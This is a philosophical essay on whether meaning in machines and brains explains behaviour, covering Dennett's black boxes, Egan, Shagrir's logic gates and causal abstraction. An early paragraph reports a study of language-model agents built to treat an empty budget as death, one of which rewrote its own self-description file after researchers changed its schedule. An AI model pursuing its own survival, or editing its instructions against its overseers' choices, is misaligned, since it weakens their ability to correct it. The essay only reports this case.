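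Help from people still makes a difference in the example of the four chargers. Suppose that staff find and recharge a flat robot before morning with probability q. With the right memory, the robot is certain to be running the next day. With a scrambled one, its chance is 1/4 + (3/4)q, so the value of its information is (3/4)(1 − q). If the staff rescue half of the flat robots, the value falls from 3/4 to 3/8. The *amount* of semantic information stays at two bits as long as there is any risk, and drops to zero when rescue is certain. The robot's memory would then mean nothing to it, though the robot and its movements were exactly as before. This result is strange if meaning is supposed to belong to the robot itself, but less so if the theory measures how much the robot has at stake.

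In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give software something to lose. They built six agents around large language models, with lasting memories and internet access, that could make payments. Each call to the model used up part of an agent's budget, and running out counted as death. Early on, the system woke one agent every five minutes through the night, which used most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval, and the agent then rewrote the file that described it to future sessions. Over about twelve weeks, the agents earned their first outside income.

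Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created artificial life. People opened the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The researchers had also removed an instruction against self-preservation from the original software, so the agents' efforts to survive were partly a result of the design. The computing costs real money, but the researchers decided that an empty budget meant death, and they could have topped it up and let the agent continue. A robot with a flat battery stops no matter what anyone decides to call it, so there is a better case that this much simpler machine needs its information.

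## Whether describing content adds to an explanation

Suppose one of these theories is right, and the number in the charging robot's memory is about a charger. An engineer can still explain every trip by tracing currents and following the program, and may see no reason to mention chargers. Daniel Dennett imagined a pair of machines to show what such an engineer would miss.

### Two black boxes

Dennett's *Two Black Boxes* (1992) is a fable about two large boxes connected by a long copper wire. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. In a few billion trials, scientists find that pressing *a* always makes the red light flash and pressing *b* always makes the green light flash. The amber light never seems to flash. Cutting the wire stops all the effects, so the scientists expect the wire to carry a simple signal, such as a low voltage for *a* and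 a high voltage for *b*.

Each press sends 10,000 bits down the wire, in a different pattern every time. Box B contains an ordinary computer with a huge program and database. The scientists can trace any string of bits through billions of operations to the 1 that turns on the red light or the 0 that turns on the green one, and they understand every step. But if they change even one bit of a string from box A, the amber light nearly always comes on, as it does for almost any random string. To find out which light a new string will turn on, they have to run it through box B or work through the operations by hand.

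Box A contains another computer, with a different program. When someone presses a button, the computer reads a fast internal clock to decide which routines to call, so it almost never sends the same string twice. The scientists also find rare exceptions, about once in a billion trials, in which *a* leads to a green string or *b* to a red one. They can now account for every circuit in both boxes, but they still do not know what the red strings have in common.

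Then the two programmers, Al and Bo, arrive and explain how the boxes work. Each had spent years filling a database with facts on subjects from baseball to biology, and had added a program that draws further conclusions from them. Button *a* makes Al's box choose a sentence that is true according to its database, translate it into English and send it in ASCII, a standard code for letters. Button *b* makes it do the same with a false sentence. Bo's box translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. It shows red for true, green for false and amber for anything that is not a well-formed English sentence.

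Now anyone can do what the scientists could not. The code for "Whales don't fly" turns on the red light, and the code for "New York is the capital of Spain" turns on the green one. The semantic description covers strings that box A has never sent, and people can use it to write new ones. It may also explain the rare exceptions, since two people who compile databases separately will probably disagree about a few things.

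The description is not exact. Philosophers in the fable object that the databases contain some errors and that some English truths are too long to send. More carefully stated, a red string is a fairly short English expression of something box B "believes", and almost all of box B's beliefs are true.

If Spain moved its capital to Seville tomorrow, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would still turn on the red light until Bo updated his database. And if Al and Bo had made all the same mistakes, *a* would turn on the red light just as reliably. So the lights depend on whether the databases agree, not on whether a particular sentence is true. Truth explains why the databases agree. Al and Bo worked separately and in different languages, but both were describing the same world.

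### Deriving the regularity

A reductionist can reply that physics determines which light comes on, given the circuits, the contents of both memories and the reading of the clock. In principle, one could derive every flash, and by going through all the possible readings, the whole regularity, including its exceptions. Dennett accepts this, and grants that some "utterly inscrutable" formal property belongs to all the red strings and no others. But he claims that only a semantic description picks them out compactly and in a way that generates new examples.

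There is also a formal description that people can understand. A string is red if box B's program can translate it and then derive it from the sentences in its memory. This description is short and does not mention meaning, but applying it requires running the program, which the scientists were already doing. It also doesn't explain why the sentences that box A sends pass box B's test. One can add that the two boxes' derivable sentences match under a translation, but that match looks like an enormous coincidence until someone explains its origin.

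Suppose a third programmer, who has never met Al or Bo, builds a box C on the same plan as box B. The semantic explanation implies that pressing *a* will turn on C's red light too, once someone connects it to box A. A derivation from the circuits of A and B implies nothing about C, so the scientists would have to open C and start again. To cover all three boxes, a derivation would have to show how facts about whales and capitals influenced what the three programmers typed. That influence is the kind of relation that causal and teleological theories identify with content. The derivation might therefore reduce content by identifying it with this relation, but it would not replace the semantic explanation, because it would still contain the semantic pattern in a longer description.

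A better objection is that "true sentence of English" is compact only for people who already know English and many facts. This weakens the claim about compactness but doesn't affect the argument from box C, because someone who has learned English and the facts can apply them to any number of boxes, whereas a circuit diagram applies to one design.

Some philosophers in the fable insist that red and green are only "as if" semantic properties. Al and Bo ask whether the philosophers would say the same if they had found the two men inside the boxes, sorting sentences by hand. Dennett adds that Bo's brain must also have some inscrutable formal property that fits his sorting, so if following formal rules excluded meaning, Bo's sorting would lack meaning too. This is a good reply to the sensitivity argument, but not to the view that the boxes' sentences get their meaning from Al and Bo, as an artefact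 gets its function from its designers' purposes.

### The intentional stance and real patterns

The fable illustrates a general view of Dennett's. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* says that he distinguishes three stances for predicting a system's behaviour. From the *physical stance*, one uses its physical make-up and the forces on it. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what its designers built it to do. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that it will do whatever best serves its goals, given its information. *Collected Papers, Volume 1* (Stich 2011) quotes Dennett as calling something an intentional system if one can successfully apply the intentional stance to it.

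This seems to admit too much, since one could predict a lectern's behaviour by saying that it wants to stay where it is. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* reports Dennett's answer, that a system has beliefs and desires only if the intentional stance is *required* to predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity. The physical stance predicts the lectern just as well. The charging robot barely meets the requirement, because anyone who knows its one rule can predict it as well as someone who talks about its goals. The intentional stance is more useful for a mixed fleet whose robots store directions in different ways.

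Whether an explanation requires describing content may depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. If they had no use for beliefs, beliefs might exist only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett replied with a prediction contest, quoted in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, in which a Martian and an Earthling watch a telephone ring in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. The Earthling can predict what happens next from what people say and want, while the Martian has to calculate it from the physics. As *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* explains, Dennett holds that an observer who used only the physics would miss something real.

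Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what he means by "real" with six pictures of 900 dots each. A program printed the same row of black and white bars in all of them and added different amounts of random noise. Anyone can transmit such a picture dot by dot in 900 bits. It contains a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Suppose noise has reversed a fraction p of the dots. Besides a short description of the bars, the best code needs about

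900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits to specify the exceptions. That is 73 bits if p is 1%, 422 if it is 10% and 730 if it is 25%. At 50% the code needs all 900 bits, so the picture no longer contains the pattern, even though the program started by printing the bars.

Dennett thinks that beliefs and goals are real patterns in behaviour, and he treats exceptions to these patterns as noise. He compares beliefs and goals to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that help us describe real forces. Other abstract points are just as well defined but useless, such as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost. He calls his position *mild realism*, and it lies between Fodor's view that beliefs are formulas in the brain and Paul Churchland's view that there are no beliefs. Researchers have since based measures of goal-directedness in AI agents on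 Dennett's idea.

The bars are a real pattern but have no meaning, so compressibility alone cannot show that a pattern is semantic. It also doesn't show that the pattern has effects. Some readers took *Real Patterns* to imply that content is epiphenomenal (present but without effect), and Dennett offered the fable as his reply. An interventionist can put the reply more exactly by noting that the light stays red when one sentence that both databases count as true is replaced with another, but turns green when it is replaced with one they count as false. The particular string is unnecessary detail, like the exact voltage in the adder.

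### Content as a gloss

Egan agrees that descriptions of content are useful but denies that they do the explaining. On her account, a computational explanation of a capacity such as seeing or reaching has two parts. The *theory proper* gives the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps it follows, and general facts about its normal surroundings. The *intentional gloss* describes the mechanism's states as being about edges or hands, so that readers can see how the theory explains the capacity.

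One of her examples is a theory of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise. In their model, the brain works out where the hand and its target are, and subtracts one position from the other:

difference = position of target − position of hand.

If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4), which gives the direction and length of the hand's movement to the cup. Egan points out that a sailor who knew the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port could use the same subtraction to set a course. A robot with a map could also use it to reach its charger. The function is the same in each case, and cups, treasure and chargers belong to the gloss.

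Egan also imagines a mechanism, Visua, that calculates depth from differences between the images in the two eyes. On Earth, its states correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, and the mechanism helps its owner see what is where just as well. The same computational theory describes the mechanism on both planets. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. This description would be less convenient for readers on Earth but no less accurate. Egan concludes that the choice of content depends on the readers' interests as well as on the mechanism.

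She treats error in the same way. In poor light, Visua may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It still computes the same function, and has made a mistake only relative to the task of seeing what is there. The trip to the desk lamp would likewise be an error relative to the task of recharging.

The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further and says that talk of what internal states represent has no place in the science. Egan replies that without such talk, theorists could not show that they had explained seeing or reaching rather than just some piece of mathematics.

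Her argument is convincing about labels such as "edge" or "charger", which can change while the mechanism stays the same, but it is less clear that she has removed content from the theory proper. She includes in the theory the fact that sharp changes in light intensity tend to mark the boundaries of objects, because otherwise the function would not explain why anyone sees anything. So she keeps the relation between internal states and the world, and mainly denies that it picks out one correct content. Oron Shagrir also objects that a mechanism's physical structure may not be enough, without content, to determine which function it computes.

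### Face cells and their axes

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts two conditions that Egan sets for content to belong to the theory proper. The content must be *essential*, so that scientists classify states partly by their content and a change in content changes the system itself. It must also be *naturalistic*, which Heemskerk takes to mean that something other than readers' convenience determines it. He argues that the content described in Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition meets both conditions.

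Chang and Tsao recorded from single neurons in macaques. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 pictures of faces and summarised the differences between the faces in 50 numbers. Twenty-five described shape, such as the hairline and the width of the face, and 25 described appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. They then used software to generate new faces from random values of these numbers. From each neuron's responses to these faces, they calculated its *axis*, a list of 50 weights showing how strongly it responded to each number. In effect, a neuron multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, a calculation called a *dot product*. Neurons in one part of the visual system mostly encoded shape, and neurons in another mostly encoded appearance. Using about 200 neurons, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces with high accuracy.

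Suppose a face were described by only two numbers, 2 for shape and 3 for appearance. A cell with the axis (1, 0) would give 2, and one with the axis (0, 1) would give 3. Heemskerk argues that both cells have the same function, since both compute a dot product, and that Chang and Tsao classified them by content. One reply is that a dot product with (1, 0) and a dot product with (0, 1) are different functions. Heemskerk answers that mathematics does not determine these weights, which record which facial features the cell responds to. That is true, but Egan could include those responses among her facts about the surroundings without calling them content.

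Heemskerk thinks such facts are too loose. Faces usually appear with hands, so the activity of a cell involved in recognising faces may also correlate with hands, which are irrelevant to that task. He proposes limiting content to what the rest of the system can *decode*, meaning recover from the cell's activity and use. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A scientist can use this neuron's firing rate to tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain cannot, so the difference is not part of the content the neuron passes on. If a difference can be decoded, changing it will affect how well the system performs its task or how it does it.

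This is an improvement because the wiring, rather than the audience, narrows down the content. But the evidence from the face cells is incomplete. Chang and Tsao did the decoding themselves and supposed that the brain could do it similarly, which Heemskerk agrees needs further testing. He also concedes that calling these cells representations of *faces* is a gloss, since the study gives technical definitions of shape and appearance but not of a face. By his standard, the charging robot's steering decodes a direction, but nothing in the robot decodes whether the lamp marks a charger or a fire exit. His argument therefore supports a sparse kind of content, while much everyday content remains a gloss, as Egan holds.

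### Rats that represent future paths

The face cells respond to something in front of the animal. In *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, Miłkowski (2017) discusses a case in which the thing represented has not happened yet. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded from 250 place cells in rats, which are neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. The rats searched an open area for food in random locations, starting from a home location that changed each day.

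At times the cells fired in bursts of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The researchers decoded each burst as a path across the floor, using the places associated with the cells. The paths tended to run from the rat's current position towards a goal it knew. Bursts that began away from home represented home more often than other places. The researchers interpreted these as future paths because the rats then took them.

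Miłkowski argues that content constrains models of the mechanism. Many models might produce similar bursts, but a good one must produce sequences that correspond to routes through the rat's surroundings. In his view, a mechanism can have the function of representing, and explaining how it does so requires describing both the mechanism and its content. He does not think that citing content competes with describing the mechanism, or that all computation involves content.

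Pfeiffer and Foster could not have predicted where a rat was about to go just from a list of which neurons fired. They also needed to know how the cells relate to places. A follower of Egan could state this relation as a correlation, for example that a certain cell usually fires when the rat is by the north wall, and predict the route without using the word "represent". But the burst occurs when the rat is somewhere else, so using the correlation to infer the rat's *present* position would give the wrong answer. The explanation has to treat the cell as standing in for a place where the rat is not, whether or not it calls this representation.

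### Robots that use the world as their model

Some robots do without such stand-ins. Rodney Brooks designed robots with layers of simple behaviours that connect sensing to movement, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. It reacted to features of its surroundings without building a description of the room or identifying anything as a can. *How Brook's Behavior-Based Robots Teach Us a Lesson About Knowledge* (2025) presents Herbert as support for *radical enactivism*, the view of the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin that much intelligent behaviour involves no content. It also discusses Packbot, a military robot that climbs stairs and turns itself upright without a map, as an example.

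The same paper argues that people are different. People store words by meaning and recognise a rabbit as the one they saw that morning. Some patients with brain damage see an apple clearly but cannot recognise what it is, and researchers have used brain activity to partly reconstruct the videos people were watching. The reconstructions are weaker evidence than they look, because they show what researchers can decode, which may be more than the brain can. The paper also says that robots need reprogramming to pursue new goals, while people reprogram themselves. That is true of Herbert, but a robot controlled by a language model can take on a new task when given a one-sentence instruction.

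Herbert's success is compatible with its states having content. On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers its grasp could be about cans, since engineers kept that part of the design because it collected them. But Herbert shows that describing content adds little when a robot responds only to what its sensors are detecting. If someone puts a screen in front of the lamp, Walter's tortoise, which has no memory of where the lamp was, goes back to looping across the floor. The charging robot keeps driving in the stored direction, and an engineer must mention a lamp that the robot no longer detects to explain why that direction is a good one.

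### Reasons as goals or as causes

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that explaining behaviour means finding its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view of explanations by reasons as the dominant position, but Sehon disagrees. His *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008) assumes an account he had defended at length in an earlier book, on which such explanations are teleological and not causal. On this account, "Josephine went upstairs to get her shoes" identifies what her behaviour was directed at, not what produced it. If he is right, explanations by reasons neither reduce to causal-formal explanations nor compete with them.

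Sehon then needs another way to tell true explanations from false ones. He holds that when two theories of an agent are otherwise equally good, it is unreasonable to believe the one that makes the agent significantly less rational. He divides this into two principles:

1. Agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, given their circumstances, what they know, and their beliefs and desires.
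2. Agents have goals that are of value, given the same things.

Without these principles, one could say that Josephine went upstairs to get to France, and make this fit the observations by attributing strange enough beliefs to her. The principles make it a better explanation that she went to get her shoes, if her father has just told her that she needs them and that they are upstairs. If she comes down with a toy and says she did not hear him, we revise the explanation. We also consider what she would have done in other circumstances. If she had believed that her shoes were in the kitchen, she would have gone there. Blushing fails this test, because a person would blush whether or not it served any goal.

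A rock also fails Sehon's test for agency. There is no reason why obeying the laws of physics should be of value to a rock, even if we call that its only desire and it always succeeds. For Sehon, an agent needs a complex set of goals. Stoutland reports in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* that Sehon also excludes heat-seeking missiles and wasps, whose apparent purposes reduce to causes, but includes cats. The charging robot is like the missile, so explanations of simple robots by their goals may be reducible even if Sehon is right about people. His view would matter more for a machine that had many goals and weighed them against one another.

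Stoutland agrees that explanations by reasons do not reduce to physical science, but argues that many of them are causal. His example is Klaus, who gives money to a beggar because he sees a poor woman in need. The explanation holds even if she is rich, because it depends on how things looked to Klaus. Without that reason he would not have given her the money, so the reason produced the action. No law implies that he will do the same next time. Stoutland follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that a cause is what an effect comes from, and that it can be enough to bring the effect about without making it inevitable. He adds that many reasons are not goals, as when someone waves because a friend has just waved.

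Stoutland's most damaging objection concerns Sehon's use of claims about what an agent would have done. Suppose Josephine would have gone to the kitchen if she had believed her shoes were there. Then her movement depended on her belief, and Stoutland finds it incredible that such claims are not causal. Interventionists would agree, because they test for this dependence. Sehon needs these claims to distinguish the goal someone acted on from a goal she merely had. Once he accepts them, he can deny that reasons are causes only by using a narrower sense of "cause", such as one that requires strict laws.

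Stoutland also rejects Kim's claim that explanations by reasons and explanations by physiology exclude each other. He says we always explain an event under some description. Physiology explains why Mary's arm moved as it did, and her wish to pull a string explains why she acted. Similarly, the circuit explains why the charging robot rotated 40 degrees, and the stored information explains why it turned towards the charger. This removes the competition between explanations but does not settle whether the information and the electrical state are two causes of the movement or one.

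According to Stoutland, Sehon accepts that if explanations by reasons are irreducible, their success is a brute fact. Stoutland thinks this success stops seeming mysterious when we reflect on how we use such explanations. With machines, there is often no mystery to begin with. Al and Bo, for example, could tell the scientists exactly why describing the strings as true and false worked.

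## Which computation a machine performs

Both sides in the dispute have so far assumed that a machine's physics determines which formal rules it follows. They disagree about whether meaning reduces to those rules. If physics does not determine the rules, meaning has nothing definite to reduce to. And if only meaning can determine them, reducing meaning to them is circular.

### One device and two logic gates

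Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* describes a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Voltages below 2.5 volts are low, those from 2.5 to 5 are middle, and those above 5 are high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To describe the gate in terms of 0 and 1, with low as 0 and high as 1, someone has to decide whether middle counts as 0 or 1.

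| Inputs | Output | Counting middle as 1 | Counting middle as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 0 |
| high, high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

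If middle counts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. If middle counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the same gate computes AND.

Reinterpreting the adder left the rule about high and low unchanged, but regrouping the voltages changes the rule itself, because it changes which voltages count as the same symbol. Both groupings are formal, since one can apply either with a voltmeter, without knowing what the wires stand for. Shagrir also puts three-band parts into the adder. With the dividing line at 5 volts it adds, but with the line at 2.5 volts both of its outputs compute OR, so it does not add.

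A physical system can fit more than one description of what it computes. Philosophers call this *computational indeterminacy*, and the engineer Ralph Slutz described a case of it in the 1950s. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, argue that a system's physical workings settle which function it computes only in special cases, and they advise care in claiming that a group of neurons computes a particular function. Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, sets out the resulting worry that computational explanation seems to need a single description at a time, yet a system that fits one such description seems to fit many.

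An obvious answer is that the gate really computes a three-valued function, and that OR and AND are two coarser descriptions of it. Shagrir (2018), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, replies that such answers may undermine the idea that two machines can perform the same computation. Suppose one adder has three-band parts and another has ordinary two-band parts. Engineers who use both to add would say that the adders compute the same function, but if the three-valued function is the real one, the adders compute different functions. One could accept this and say that the two machines still match under a coarser description. But the three-band adder has several coarser descriptions, and addition is only one of them, so we would still have to ask which one explains what the machine does.

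### What could choose between them

Shagrir's own view is that content chooses. His argument in *Content, Computation and Externalism* has four steps:

1. A physical system can implement several formal structures at once.
2. A computational description of the system mentions only the structure that underlies the task in question.
3. Something besides implementation must therefore pick out that structure.
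4. What picks it out is some aspect of the content of the system's states.

To support the second step, he imagines a part of the human visual system that, like Egan's Visua, works out depth. He also imagines creatures with a physically identical part in their auditory system, where it works out a property of sounds. If seeing depends on one grouping of the tissue's electrical states and hearing on another, scientists would say the two parts perform different computations, and vision researchers would not care that the tissue could also support hearing.

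This conflicts with Egan's account, which treats descriptions of content as only a gloss on the computation. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir develops the objection with a simpler gate that has only two bands and gives a high output if either input is high. The gate controls a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side. In one set-up, a high voltage signals pressure and the arm moves if either sensor detects pressure, so OR explains the movement. In another, a low voltage signals pressure and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it, so AND explains the movement. If content makes the difference between OR and AND, and content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan cannot easily accept this, because she holds that computational structures are as real as written texts.

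Egan answered in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference is causal. The gate's response to a given voltage is an internal fact about it. Which voltages it receives when someone presses a sensor is an external fact, but not one about representation. Once we specify what the gate does with each input, she says, semantic facts determine nothing further.

She is right about the arm. Someone who traced the wires from the sensors through the gate to the motor could predict every movement without asking what the voltages mean. The three-band gate is a harder case, because two machines can have identical wiring and still need different descriptions. Suppose two robots in different warehouses each have the gate, with a light sensor on each input and an output that sets the speed of the wheels. A low output stops the wheels, a middle output turns them slowly and a high output turns them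 fast.

In the first warehouse, the robot has to leave the floor, at any speed, when a warning lamp comes on. OR explains its success, because it moves if either sensor picks up at least moderate light. In the second warehouse, it has to get through a fire door before the door shuts, which requires full speed. AND explains its success there, because it gets through only if both sensors pick up bright light. The robot's wiring is the same in both warehouses, all the way to the wheels. Shagrir (2018) argues more generally that a device's interactions with its immediate surroundings do not remove every indeterminacy.

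According to Shagrir, one gate is an OR gate and the other an AND gate because the voltages in the two robots represent different things. A rival answer appeals to *wide functions*, which depend on what a device does for a larger system or in its surroundings. The first warehouse uses the robot because moving at any speed clears the floor, so the gate's function there is to separate no movement from some movement. This groups the middle voltage with the high one without assuming that either represents anything, just as hearts and legs have functions without being about anything.

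Shagrir replies that his view accounts better for the outside facts that matter, but for these robots the appeal to functions seems simpler. Each robot's function already determines whether it computes OR or AND. On a theory like Millikan's, the same facts would also determine what the voltages mean, but that meaning wouldn't be needed to determine which computation the robot performs.

A gate comes with a data sheet, which states the voltage above which a wire counts as 1. For most commercial hardware, this settles which computation the gate performs, but the data sheet records what the designers intended, and a reductionist would then have to explain their intentions. Brains and trained neural networks have no data sheet. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir nevertheless argue, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, that the methods scientists use to confirm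 physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description. A scientist who recorded when each robot succeeded could discover that OR suits one and AND the other, though the record would have to include the floor and the door.

These answers have different consequences for reduction. If Shagrir is right, a machine's content cannot be derived from its formal rules, because the rules already depend on the content. That blocks a reduction of content to form, but not a reduction of both to something else. Shagrir (2022) says in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that a semantic view of computation is compatible with explaining the mind in natural terms, though he sees little evidence that computation helps to do so. If wide functions determine which computation a machine performs, form does not depend on meaning, but a reduction has to include the machine's history or surroundings.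 Egan's reply allows a narrower base for the reduction, but that base determines only how the gate responds to voltages, and for the warehouse robots this response fits OR and AND equally well.

### Content that makes a difference from outside

Harbecke and Shagrir use indeterminacy to answer the sensitivity argument, the argument that content has no effects because computation responds only to form. Rescorla had rejected the premise about computation, but Harbecke and Shagrir argue that content can be causally relevant even if that premise is true.

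When a warehouse robot computes OR, no step depends on what 1 stands for. But if content determines which voltages count as 1, it determines whether the robot computes OR or AND. Content could then affect which computation the robot performs without affecting how that computation proceeds.

A sceptic can object by imagining the two robots swapped overnight. If Shagrir is right, each now performs a different computation, yet its wheels turn exactly as they would have in the old warehouse. The swap changes which fact about the movement matters, that the robot moved at all or that it moved fast. The objection depends on how higher-level causes relate to physical ones, and Harbecke and Shagrir remain neutral on that question. Someone who already accepts "the robot cleared the floor" as an effect in its own right can count content among its causes, but someone who requires a difference in how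 the wheels turn cannot.

### Walls that run programs

The three-band gate computes two functions, but Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that ordinary objects perform far more computations than that. Philosophers call their arguments *triviality arguments*. In 1988 Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system open to its surroundings implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In 1992 Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

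A small example illustrates Putnam's construction. Suppose a robot searches, drives, searches and drives again, spending a minute in each state. Over the same four minutes, a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, p₁ to p₄. We can define "search" as being in p₁ or p₃ and "drive" as being in p₂ or p₄. Under these definitions, the rock also goes through search, drive, search, drive, and each state followed from the one before by physical law. We could have matched the rock to any other sequence of four states in the same way. If this is all it takes to follow a program, we learn nothing about a robot from being told that it follows one.

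This construction is weak because it covers only what actually happened. With a fresh battery the robot would have kept searching, but the grouping does not determine what the rock would have done in a corresponding case. David Chalmers proposed in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the formal structure, meaning that its physical states cause one another in the way the formal rules require. He also divided the total state into components and required a physical counterpart for each. The rock has no separate parts that correspond to the robot's battery reading and its stored direction.

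As Shagrir points out, this answer does not affect his argument. He claims only that some systems implement more than one structure, not that everything computes everything, and the three-band gate would behave as both an OR gate and an AND gate for *any* inputs. Shagrir has a different reason to deny that rocks compute, since he thinks computing requires states that represent something.

### When an algorithm matches a network

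Researchers can test these questions on neural networks because they can change any value inside a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the mathematics of interventions to state what the "mirroring" should consist of. They start from a *causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value either to a constant or from the values of other variables. A simple intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen constant.

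Let L be a detailed, low-level model, such as a neural network, and let H be a high-level model, such as an algorithm. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H. Another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The maps must satisfy

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with the intervention ω(i))

for every low-level intervention i that ω covers. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, makes it on the algorithm and runs that. Both routes must end in the same place. *Causal abstraction* is the relation between a detailed model and a simpler one that match in this way.

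Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a task from research on animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. Two matching pairs call for "yes", and so do two mismatched pairs. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can. A natural algorithm makes three checks, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different":

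- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Their hand-built network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs adds up weighted values from the layer before and replaces a negative total with 0. Writing x for inputs, h for the first hidden layer and k for the second, the rules are:

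h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means the two relations are the same, and a positive output means they are different. The translation from network to algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, and B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

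Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, so the first two differ and the last two match. The middle column below shows an ordinary run. In the last column, a researcher replaces h₃ and h₄ with 0 and 1, their values in another run where the last two inputs are 0 and 1.

| | Ordinary run | Run with h₃ and h₄ replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
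| Total at the output | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| y | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | different | same |
| Algorithm | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, so C = 0 | B₁ = 0, B₂ held at 0, so C = 1 |

The columns match the algorithm in both cases. The match in the last column matters more, because a network that had only memorised the sixteen possible answers might have passed the ordinary test but failed this one.

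The translation does not cover every state a researcher could force on the network. With inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are never both 1, because each is positive only when the other is 0. If a researcher set both to 1 and left h₃ and h₄ at 0, both pairs would translate to "same", so the answer should also be "same". But the network would output 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different". The definition permits maps that leave such states out, so the match holds only for hidden values that real inputs produce.

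Networks that learn from examples are rarely organized this simply. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the task and looked for groups of units that served as B₁ and B₂. They found none until they *rotated* the space of the layer's activity. If we plot the activity of two units as a point on a graph, the variable the network uses may be the point's position along a diagonal, which neither unit gives by itself. A rotation turns the axes so that one runs along that diagonal.

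A *translation* here is any such reversible redescription of a system's states. Geiger and colleagues define implementation in two stages, first a translation from some permitted class and then a grouping of the translated variables. One of their examples raises the question of which translations to permit. One part of a circuit compares the first pair, and another computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No part compares the second pair. Yet one can recover B₂ by checking whether the circuit's two results agree, since the final answer is "same" exactly when the two comparisons agree. Under a suitable translation, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm with three checks, although many people would deny that it compares the second pair.

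### From an algorithm's steps to what they represent

Do h₃ and h₄ together *represent* whether the last two inputs match? Geiger and colleagues apply three criteria from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding. For a state to represent a property in some task:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state can represent the property wrongly.

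The hand-built network seems to meet all three. The units h₃ and h₄ are equal exactly when the last two inputs are, and the network needs this to answer correctly. After the replacement in the table, the units indicated a mismatch although the last two inputs were both 1, so the network gave the wrong answer.

This would derive the content of the inner states from the algorithm and the content of the inputs and outputs. The reduction would be partial, because it takes the content of the inputs and outputs as given. Geiger and colleagues set aside the question of where the inputs get their content.

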